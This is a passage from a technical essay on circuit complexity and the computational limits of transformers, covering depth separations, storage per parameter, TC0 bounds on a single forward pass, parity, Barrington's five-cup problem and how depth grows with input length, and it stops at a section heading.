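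Adding one hidden layer can exponentially reduce the number of units a network needs to approximate a function. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2016) gives an example, a function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can use the first to square each input number, add the squares to get the squared distance, and use the second to apply the right function to the result. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output varies along only one direction of the input space, and the number of units needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

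Both theorems show that parameter count alone doesn't determine what a network can represent. But they use functions designed to be hard for shallow networks, so they don't show that everyday tasks require great depth.

### From programs to circuits

The functions that a program can compute in a reasonable time form a much larger class of structured functions. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved in *Relations Among Complexity Measures* (1979) that a circuit with roughly $T \log T$ gates can perform a computation of $T$ steps.

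Pippenger and Fischer model a computer as a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on tapes one cell at a time. The simplest equivalent circuit has a row of cells for each step, representing the whole tape. Each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above, so a handful of gates can compute it. With $T$ steps and up to $T$ cells in use, this takes about $T^2$ gates. Most of them only copy cells that the machine didn't visit, but they can't be left out because the machine's position at each step may depend on the input. Pippenger and Fischer avoid this by rewriting the program so that the machine follows the same path over its tapes for every input of a given length. The new program takes about $\log T$ times as many steps, but each step needs gates only for the cells the machine visits. For a trillion steps, $T^2$ is 10²⁴ and $T \log T$ is about 4 × 10¹³, ignoring constant factors.

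A neural network can simulate such a circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − x is a NOT gate, and every other gate can be built from these two. So a circuit can be converted into a feed-forward network with about as many units as the circuit has gates and a few nonzero weights per unit.

Any feasible program therefore has a feasible circuit, if "feasible" allows some overhead. The overhead is larger for ordinary computers than for Turing machines, because an ordinary program can access any address in memory. A straightforward circuit needs a switch across the whole memory for each access, so its size is about the number of steps times the size of the memory. The circuit may also need nearly as many layers as the program takes steps, and K3 has only 93 layers. However, a model that uses chain of thought can reuse the same weights for each iteration of a loop,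 whereas a circuit needs a separate copy of the loop each time.

Asking whether a superintelligent policy fits in a network of feasible size is therefore close to asking whether a feasible program could carry it out. Anyone who believes that no feasible network is large enough has to explain why no feasible program could carry out the policy either.

### Bits stored per parameter

The counting bound allows up to 16 bits of information in a 16-bit parameter, but trained networks store much less. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of GPT-style models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by memorising.

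The measurement compares how many bits it takes to write down the data with and without the model. For example, a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, specifying that token takes only 2 more bits, so the model has supplied 9. As Morris and colleagues increased the amount of data, the total stored in each model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the figure only slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.8.

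If each parameter stores 3.6 bits, a trillion parameters could store an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every 41-bit input. The counting bound allows 43-bit inputs, so a fourfold loss of storage shortens the inputs by only two bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) made an earlier estimate in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on synthetic facts, such as the birthplaces of invented people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of every design they tried stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

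Allen-Zhu and Li also tested two techniques that current large models use. Compressing trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models trained with 4-bit weights from the start might do better. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. This suggests that most of K3's parameters add to its storage capacity, including those inactive for a given token.

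The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends heavily on what it has to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter over 96 training runs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to relate the number of facts a closed model knows to its likely size. It also cites Lu and colleagues' estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

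All of these experiments measure the storage of information that a network cannot derive. A network that has learned to add can answer 10⁴⁰ questions without storing any of the answers, so bits per parameter limit how many unrelated facts a model can store much more directly than they limit its skills.

### Functions proved to need large circuits

By Shannon's argument, almost every function of 100 bits needs about 10²⁸ gates. Proving that a particular function needs a large circuit is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every smaller circuit, including those that use tricks nobody has thought of. In 2022, Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved that a particular function of $n$ bits needs at least about $3.1n$ two-input gates, or about 310 for 100 bits. This was the best such result for general circuits until November 2026.

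These results concern explicit functions, usually meaning functions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Without such a condition the task would be trivial, since one could name the first function in some fixed order that has no small circuit.

The first bound to grow faster than $n$ came from an AI-written OpenAI paper of 24 November 2026 on matrix multiplication. One step of the proof concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. The complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that this step implies a bound for general Boolean circuits, meaning circuits that work on bits. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) then supplied the connecting proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For a list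 of $2^w$ words with $2w$ bits each, and so $n = 2w \cdot 2^w$ bits in total, a circuit needs more than

$$\frac{n\,w^{\eta} - 3n}{4}$$

gates, for some η greater than zero and all large enough $w$. Since $w$ is close to $\log n$, this is only slightly more than a multiple of $n$. The true number is at most about $n \log n$, because a circuit can sort the list and compare neighbouring words. The proof gives no value for η. If η were 0.1, the formula would rule out nothing for lists of fewer than $2^{59{,}049}$ words, so the result is a landmark in theory and has no bearing yet on networks that anyone could build.

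Two other AI-written results from the same week give stronger bounds, but for algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply whole numbers or fractions instead of combining bits. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Both proofs concern the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix, which is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of gates needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in $n$, though the proven bounds are less than exponential. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For matrices as wide as K3's vectors, this lower bound is about 240 million, while the schoolbook method uses 370 billion multiplications.

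| Problem | Type of circuit | Proved minimum number of gates | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element distinctness, $n$ bits | Boolean | $n(\log n)^{\eta}$, up to a constant factor | about $n \log n$ |
| Permanent, $n \times n$ | Algebraic | $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some $c > 0$ | about $2^n$ |
| Matrix product, $n \times n$ | Algebraic | $n^{2.25}/2$ | about $n^{2.25}$ |

Neither algebraic result has been proved for Boolean circuits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a function that is hard for algebraic circuits might be easy for Boolean circuits. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects the 2.25 bound on matrix multiplication to hold for Boolean circuits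 too, but nobody has proved it. Boolean bounds are the ones that would limit neural networks on real hardware, because those networks work with rounded numbers and a Boolean circuit can simulate everything they do.

Because unconditional bounds are so weak, most statements that a problem is hard are conditional results, theorems that hold only if some unproved conjecture is true. One popular conjecture failed in October 2026. The exponential-time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an OpenAI proof that a faster algorithm exists, with running time

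$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \, 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. This is still far more than polynomial time, and P ≠ NP remains unproved. But researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and those results now need a different justification.

No known method could therefore prove that a superintelligent policy is too large for a feasible network. Mathematicians can barely show that checking a list for duplicates takes more than a constant number of gates per bit, even though that problem is exactly defined. They have proved much stronger bounds for restricted circuits. For example, computing parity takes exponentially many gates in a circuit with a fixed depth and only AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so theorems about shallow circuits are more useful for finding the limits of a single forward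 pass.

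## What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass is a kind of shallow circuit. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have proved that certain shallow circuits cannot compute some simple functions. These results limit what a transformer can compute before it produces its next token, but the same limits do not apply to an answer that follows a long chain of thought.

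### Circuit classes

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes one bit from the input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives a yes-or-no answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route through it, and therefore the number of steps that must run in sequence however much hardware is available.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. Each complexity class below contains all the problems that circuit families of a certain shape can solve. The circuits' size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

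| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | fixed | adding two $n$-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | fixed | multiplying two $n$-bit numbers |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | proportional to $\log n$ | evaluating a logical formula |
| P | any of these | any polynomial | evaluating a circuit described in the input |

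A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta also require each circuit family to be uniform, so a simple program can generate the circuit for any given $n$. Without this requirement, a family could store the answers to problems that no computer can solve, one answer per circuit. Under this condition, P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

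Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{AC0} \subsetneq \mathrm{TC0} \subseteq \mathrm{NC1} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can count the 1s among $n$ bits in depth proportional to $\log n$, so a small circuit of them can replace a majority gate. NC1 lies inside P because a computer can evaluate the gates one at a time. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, since no AC0 family computes majority. Nobody has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, or that NC1 is strictly smaller than P. No proof rules out majority circuits of fixed depth solving every problem in P, though hardly any researcher expects this.

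### Why one pass lies in TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC0 contains every yes-or-no problem that a log-precision transformer can solve in one pass. Log precision means that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. For a context of about a million tokens, like Kimi K3's, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the assumption is close to the 16 or 32 bits that real hardware uses. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (David Chiang, 2025) extends the theorem to numbers with polynomially many bits. The restriction to yes-or-no problems matters little, because 17 or 18 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 160,000.

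Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then joins the circuits together. With fixed-point numbers and fixed-width vectors, two kinds of small circuit are enough.

The first is a lookup table for short inputs. An input of $c \log_2 n$ bits can take only $n^c$ values. The circuit has one AND gate to detect each value and one OR gate for each output bit, connected to the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. With a level of NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size. Such a table can multiply or divide two numbers, take an exponential, or apply max(0, t), and it can also round the result.

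The second circuit adds $n$ numbers, which together have too many bits for a table. For each possible total $t$, one majority gate tests whether the sum is at least $t$. A bit worth 8 feeds into the gate eight times, a bit worth 4 four times, and constant inputs set the threshold. To add 3, 1 and 2, for example, the circuit needs gates for totals from 1 to 9, since three two-bit numbers add up to at most 9. The gates for 1 to 6 output 1 and those for 7 to 9 output 0. The total is therefore 6, and a further level of gates writes it in binary as 110. If each number has $c \log_2 n$ bits, there are only about $n^{c+1}$ possible totals, so the circuit's size remains polynomial.

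A transformer layer then becomes the following sequence:

1. A table at each position turns the vector $x_i$ into its query, key and value.
2. A table for each pair of positions turns a query and a key into a score $s_{ij}$, and another turns the score into $e^{s_{ij}}$.
3. An addition circuit sums these exponentials for each position, and a table divides by the sum to give the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$.
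4. Tables multiply each weight by its value, and addition circuits sum the products.
5. A last table at each position applies the output matrix and the feed-forward part, and adds the results to the original vector.

All positions and attention heads go through these stages in parallel. Each table has depth 3 and each addition has depth 4, so a layer has depth 26, and 93 layers have a depth of about 2,400. This depth is the same for every input length, as TC0 requires.

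The tables are a device for the proof. For a vector as wide as K3's, a table would have more than $2^{100{,}000}$ rows, and ordinary multiplication circuits would do the same job with far fewer gates. The proof doesn't cover the 69 layers of K3 that keep a running summary, because each update acts on the result of the previous one and the chain of updates does not reduce to one long sum.

The theorem can also be stated in terms of logic. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that TC0 contains exactly the string properties that a first-order logic sentence can express if it may use majority quantifiers and refer to the binary digits of positions. Such a sentence combines phrases like "for some position", "for every position" and "for most positions". A log-precision transformer's yes-or-no behaviour in one pass is therefore equivalent to one such sentence, whose length does not depend on the length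 of the text.

### Other kinds of attention and precision

Theorists also study simpler forms of attention. With unique hard attention, each head copies the value at the one position with the highest score. With average hard attention, it takes the average over all positions that tie for the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results:

| Attention | Bits per number | One pass lies in | Can it solve every problem in that class? |
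|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | any number | AC0 | no |
| Softmax or average hard | fixed | AC0 | yes, if the vectors may widen with $n$ |
| Softmax or average hard | proportional to $\log n$ | TC0 | yes, if the vectors may widen with $n$ |

Unique hard attention needs no majority gates because it never sums across positions. An AND gate can check that one position's score beats all the others, and OR gates can then copy its value. Extra precision doesn't help. Each new vector depends on only a few vectors from the layer before, so the number of different vectors stays polynomial in $n$, and a label of about $\log n$ bits can replace each one.

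Softmax attention with a fixed number of bits is weak for a different reason: rounding stops it from counting over long enough texts. A head can count how often a word occurs by spreading its attention evenly over all $n$ positions, which gives each a weight of $1/n$, but $1/n$ rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough. Sums can also stop growing, as the 16-bit total did at 2,048. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so they belong in the AC0 row for texts of unlimited length. But 20 bits are enough to count to a million, so TC0 describes them better at the lengths in use today.

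The answers in the second and third rows come from Zhiyuan Li and colleagues. Their paper *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a near-converse of the TC0 theorem. Log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the width of their vectors may grow as a power of $n$. With $n$ numbers in each vector, the token at position $i$ can put its bit in slot $i$, and evenly spread attention can gather the whole input in one vector. Each feed-forward part can then evaluate one level of a circuit. Two hidden units are enough for a gate that tests whether a sum $s$ of bits is at least $k$, because max(0, s − k + 1) − max(0, s − k) is 1 if s ≥ k and 0 otherwise.

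For a million tokens, this construction needs vectors at least a million numbers wide, while K3's are 7,168 wide. A real network of fixed width can therefore solve only some of the problems in TC0. TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting, so a single pass that could do everything in it would be powerful.

### Parity

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0 but not in AC0. A TC0 circuit can use one gate for each $k$ to test whether at least $k$ bits are 1. For the input 1011, the gates for 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0, so exactly three bits are 1. The circuit answers "odd" if the count is 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number.

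No AC0 family can do this. The proof sets most of the input bits to 0 or 1 at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0 and becomes a constant, and an OR gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 1. The surviving gates have so few live inputs that the bottom two levels can swap places and merge with the level above, which makes the circuit shallower. After a few rounds almost nothing is left of the circuit, but the answer still depends on every bit that remains free. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of depth $k$ needs about

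$$2^{\,n^{1/(k-1)}}$$

gates to compute parity, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a million bits, that is about $2^{1000}$ gates at depth 3 but only about $2^2$ at depth 21, so the bound says nothing useful about deep circuits at realistic lengths.

Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) proves that no transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads can compute parity for inputs of every length. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make the heads attend almost entirely to those bits. The output then depends on only a limited number of the other bits, whereas parity depends on all of them. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture and holds for any numerical precision and any feed-forward computation.

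Hahn's result for softmax attention is weaker and requires more assumptions. The network's weights must stay the same for all input lengths $n$, the position vectors must be bounded, and each part of the network must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes at most in proportion to its input. If all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, no position gets an attention weight above $e^{2B}/n$. Changing one token other than the last then changes the final probability by at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$. But flipping any single bit reverses the parity, so two inputs that differ only in one such token have opposite answers and get nearly the same probability. The network therefore can't give a high probability to the right answer for both, and the average probability it gives to the right answer approaches $1/2$ as the input grows.

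A network can nevertheless give the right answer every time, with its output only barely on the correct side of one half. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer softmax transformer that does this for inputs of every length. The first layer computes the fraction of bits that are 1. The network then compares this fraction with $i/n$ at each position $i$, and the position where they match shows whether the count is odd or even. The margin shrinks as the input grows, as Hahn's theorem requires. Chiang and Cholak could make the network arbitrarily confident by adding layer normalization, which can magnify small differences and need not satisfy Hahn's Lipschitz condition. Hahn's softmax theorem relies on no unproven conjecture, but layer normalization, a standard component of real transformers, is enough to get around it.

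### Permutations of five objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each input token rearranges them in one of the 120 possible ways. The problem is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. The same problem arises in a program that repeatedly shuffles the contents of five variables.

With two cups, this is parity, because each token either swaps them or leaves them alone, and only the number of swaps matters. With three or more, the order matters too, so counting how often each rearrangement occurs is no longer enough. For example, starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two places and then the second and third gives BCADE, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

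The problem lies in NC1 because a circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million tokens take 20 rounds. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is also NC1-complete, meaning that a very simple conversion turns any NC1 problem into this one. His conversion encodes logic gates as rearrangements. Take the following two:

- α moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1.
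- β moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1.

Four steps in sequence compute "x AND y": α if x is true, β if y is true, the reverse of α if x is true, and the reverse of β if y is true. If x is false, only β and its reversal remain, so the cups end where they started. The same holds for α if y is false. If both are true, the four steps together move the cup in place 1 to place 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 to 1. Like α and β, this is a single cycle through all five places, so after relabelling it can serve as the input to another gate. NOT gates need only one extra rearrangement, which can merge with a neighbouring one.

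Each level of AND gates multiplies the number of steps by four, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a string of at most $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ rearrangements, each of which depends on one input bit. The construction needs at least five cups, because with four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually produces only strings that leave every cup in place. TC0 circuits can solve the problem with four or fewer cups.

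If a TC0 circuit family solved the five-cup problem, Barrington's conversion would turn it into TC0 circuits for everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the five-cup problem for all lengths in one pass. Under the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P, one pass is also not enough for such a transformer to evaluate every circuit described in its input.

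Both limits also concern a fixed network whose input grows without bound. K3 has 93 layers, and combining a million rearrangements in pairs takes only 20 rounds, so the theorem does not rule out weights that would let a network of K3's depth follow the cups over its whole context. In a discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), one participant conceded that matching asymptotic results with real systems is hard, and added that a "shallow" network still has hundreds of layers. The theorem is more informative about how the required depth grows than about whether a particular model fails at a particular length.

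Some problems can be proven to lie outside TC0 without assuming any conjecture. Deciding which player can force a win in chess on an $n \times n$ board, with no limit on the number of moves, takes exponential time on any computer, so a single pass cannot do it. Because this limit applies to every computer, it hardly distinguishes transformers from other machines. The permanent of a matrix is a more informative example. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it, but whether an ordinary computer can do so in polynomial time is still unknown.

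### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue, listed the question of whether TC0 differs from NC1 as open on 10 August 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) highlights three of the results in theoretical computer science, none of which separates the two classes: the unique games conjecture, a way to remove randomness from algorithms that use very little memory, and a faster method of matrix multiplication.

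The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not help either. Fortnow wrote on *Computational Complexity* that they provide no technique that can handle the full power of computation needed to separate traditional complexity classes. The other November bounds that Aaronson celebrated in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, concern arithmetic operations on numbers, not majority circuits. The question therefore seems to have still been open in early December 2026.

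The strongest known bounds are a long way from a separation. One measure of a circuit is its number of wires, meaning connections between gates. According to *TC0 wires*, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}, \qquad c \approx 2.41,$$

wires to compute parity. Threshold gates are majority gates whose inputs may have different weights. Ignoring constant factors, a million bits require 2.7 million wires at depth 3, but barely more than one wire per bit at depth 10. Even for circuits with only two levels of threshold gates, the record was below $n^2$ gates until Chen, Tal and Wang raised it in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026) to about $n^{2.5}$. Their hard function is not an everyday one. Computing it may take exponential time even with free answers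 to NP problems.

A small improvement could still show that TC0 differs from NC1. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that the two differ if the formula above holds for an NC1-complete problem with every constant $c$ greater than 1, at all large enough depths. Evaluating logical formulas and the five-cup problem are both NC1-complete. A bound only slightly above one wire per bit would then imply a bound greater than any polynomial.

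The main obstacle to such a proof is the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in 1997. Most lower-bound proofs identify a property that nearly all functions have but no function with a small circuit has, and that is easy to check from a function's table of values. Checking for this property would distinguish functions with small circuits from random ones. But Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions in TC0 that no efficient test can distinguish from random functions if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Under those assumptions, a proof of this kind cannot show that any function needs TC0 circuits of more than polynomial size.

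Experts disagree about how quickly AI might overcome such obstacles. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Eight days later, Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he would not see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine". Even such a proof would not settle whether the five-cup problem is in TC0, because TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P and could still be equal.

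### Composing functions

*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2024) avoids the open question by limiting how much information can move between positions, rather than how much computing a network can do. Its bound therefore needs no conjecture about circuits.

Suppose a one-layer transformer reads a text that lists the bosses of a thousand people, then the landlords of a thousand people, and ends with a question about who the landlord of Ann's boss is. Each head at the last position has one query, which can search for Ann's boss but not for the boss's landlord, because the vector at that position doesn't yet contain the boss's name. The heads would therefore have to collect the landlord of every possible boss from the second list, which takes about 10,000 bits. With $H$ heads, vectors of width $d$ and $p$ bits per number, attention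 can deliver only about $Hdp$ bits. If $Hdp$ is much smaller than 10,000, the layer must fail for some versions of the lists. A second layer solves the problem because it can search for the name that the first layer found.

Chen and colleagues generalised this to a chain of $L$ functions, where the result of each lookup determines the next. They proved that a decoder with $L$ layers cannot answer such questions on inputs of length $n$ if

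$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

With one more layer, exponentially narrower vectors are enough for the task. The proof treats the positions as players who each hold part of the input and exchange short messages, then shows that there are sets of inputs the players can't tell apart. Each player may do unlimited computation on its own, so the bound holds however powerful the feed-forward part is.

The theorem requires masking, the rule that each position in a decoder draws only on itself and earlier positions. Chen and colleagues showed that an encoder, which has no such rule, can solve a task of this kind with exponentially fewer layers. Extending the method to encoders would be difficult because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, lower bounds for encoders imply lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that current techniques can't handle.

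The bound does not constrain models of realistic size. K3 has 96 heads, vectors of width 7,168 and 16-bit numbers, so $Hdp$ is about 11 million. Even if it had only two layers, the exponent would be 1/256, and the theorem would apply only to inputs of more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ tokens. The theorem matters because it proves, without relying on a conjecture, that additional layers can do something that would otherwise require much wider layers.

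### The exponential-time hypothesis

Other theorems limit how fast attention can be computed. With standard attention, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general if the strong exponential-time hypothesis is true. Josh Alman and Zhao Song sharpened this result in 2023, proving under the same hypothesis that even approximating attention takes nearly quadratic time once the numbers in the queries and keys exceed a certain size. They also showed that a nearly linear-time algorithm exists below that size.

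Both results build on the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of $n$ vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether any vector in the first list has a dot product of zero with any vector in the second. If the first list is used as queries and the second as keys, attention computes these dot products. One can scale the scores so that an orthogonal pair contributes $e^0 = 1$ to a softmax sum and every other pair contributes almost nothing. One can then tell from the sums whether an orthogonal pair exists, so a fast method for attention would give a fast method for orthogonal vectors. The strong hypothesis implies that no such method exists when the vectors have somewhat more than $\log n$ entries.

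That hypothesis is false because it implies the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, which AI-written proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026 with a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. The improvement is purely asymptotic. The exponent in OpenAI's running time is $n$ times a factor of about $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, this factor is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.49 for 10⁸⁰. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method behind today's practical solvers.

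The two hypotheses behind the quadratic-time theorems have therefore failed, but as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity, this does not make the theorems' conclusions false. Researchers can still assume directly that orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time, and the results about attention would follow. The refutation does not affect the limits of a single pass, because the proof that log-precision transformers lie in TC0 uses no unproved assumption, and the limit on the five-cup problem depends only on whether TC0 differs from NC1.

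## Extra depth, loops and filler tokens

Real networks have a maximum input length, so whether a network is deep enough for a task depends in practice on how quickly the required depth grows with input length. Some tasks need very few rounds of parallel computation even on a million tokens, while others may need a million sequential steps.

### Combining steps in pairs

Suppose a piece sits on a strip of three squares. Each token moves it one square right (R) or left (L), but the piece stays put if the move would take it off the strip. Following a million tokens one at a time takes a million steps.

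A faster method writes each token as a list of where the piece ends up if it starts on square 1, 2 or 3. R becomes (2, 3, 3) and L becomes (1, 1, 2). Two neighbouring lists combine into one list of the same size:

| Tokens | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, R | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| R, L | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L, R, R, L | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row follows from the two rows above it, without going back to the single tokens. The combinations within a round don't depend on each other, so parallel hardware can do them all at once. Each round halves the number of lists, so 20 rounds are enough for a million tokens and 30 for a billion.

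This works for any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states whose next state depends only on its current state and the next token. The five-cup problem is an example with 120 states, one for each order of the cups.

Pairing can fail when a machine has too many states. A program with 100 bits of memory has $2^{100}$ possible states, and a list would need an entry for each. Some such programs have a shorter description, but nobody has found one for others. For example, "add 3, then add 5" can be shortened to "add 8". The standard example of a program with no known shorter description is one that evaluates a circuit described in the input, because each gate may depend on the results of many earlier gates. This problem is P-complete, meaning every problem in P converts to it easily. A fast parallel method for it would therefore speed up everything an ordinary computer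 can do in polynomial time, which few researchers think possible.

If a task of this kind takes one layer per step, a network with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, can perform 93 steps. A layer could cover several steps at once with a lookup table, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that the width this requires grows exponentially with the number of steps per layer.

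### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned the pairing idea into a layer count. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. For any regular language and any length $n$, they proved that a transformer with

$$4 \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers can recognise every string up to that length, where the brackets mean rounding up. A context of a million tokens takes 85 layers. With 93 layers the formula allows about 4.2 million tokens, and with 32 layers only 64. These are guarantees, so a cleverer construction might do better.

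The theorem covers a transformer of K3's depth but not K3 itself, because only 24 of K3's layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. It also assumes average hard attention and a slightly modified layer normalization. Even so, about a hundred layers are enough for the five-cup problem at the input lengths in use today, although probably no fixed depth is enough for inputs of every length.

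Repeated doubling also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The transformer first marks every pair of points that are directly connected. It then marks a pair $(i, j)$ if $(i, k)$ and $(k, j)$ are both marked for some midpoint $k$, which finds all paths of up to two links. The next two rounds find paths of up to four and then eight links. For $n$ points, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction has $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, and some of its attention heads can attend to later tokens.

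A graph with 100 points therefore needs 32 layers. But the construction also adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. For 100 points that is a million tokens, nearly all of K3's context window, so the context window limits the size of the graph long before the number of layers does.

Greater width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length. They also trained ordinary transformers on a version of the five-cup problem with the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The training set had 100 million sequences, and the networks had to give the arrangement after every token. For each depth and width, the researchers recorded the furthest position $n$ at which their best network was still at least 95% accurate.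 The results closely followed two formulas, where $d$ is the number of layers and $w$ the width:

- With 512 numbers per vector and 6 to 24 layers, $d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$.
- With 6 layers and 128 to 1,024 numbers per vector, $n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$.

By the first formula, going from 6 layers to 24 extends the range from about 23 tokens to about 310. By the second, doubling the width adds only seven tokens, and a six-layer network would need vectors of about 840,000 numbers to reach 100 tokens. The trained networks needed 4.8 more layers per doubling of length, close to the 4 in the theorem, so they used layers almost as efficiently as the solution in the proof. Extrapolating the first formula to a million tokens gives 80 layers, though the experiments stopped at 1,024.

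### Shortcuts that training finds

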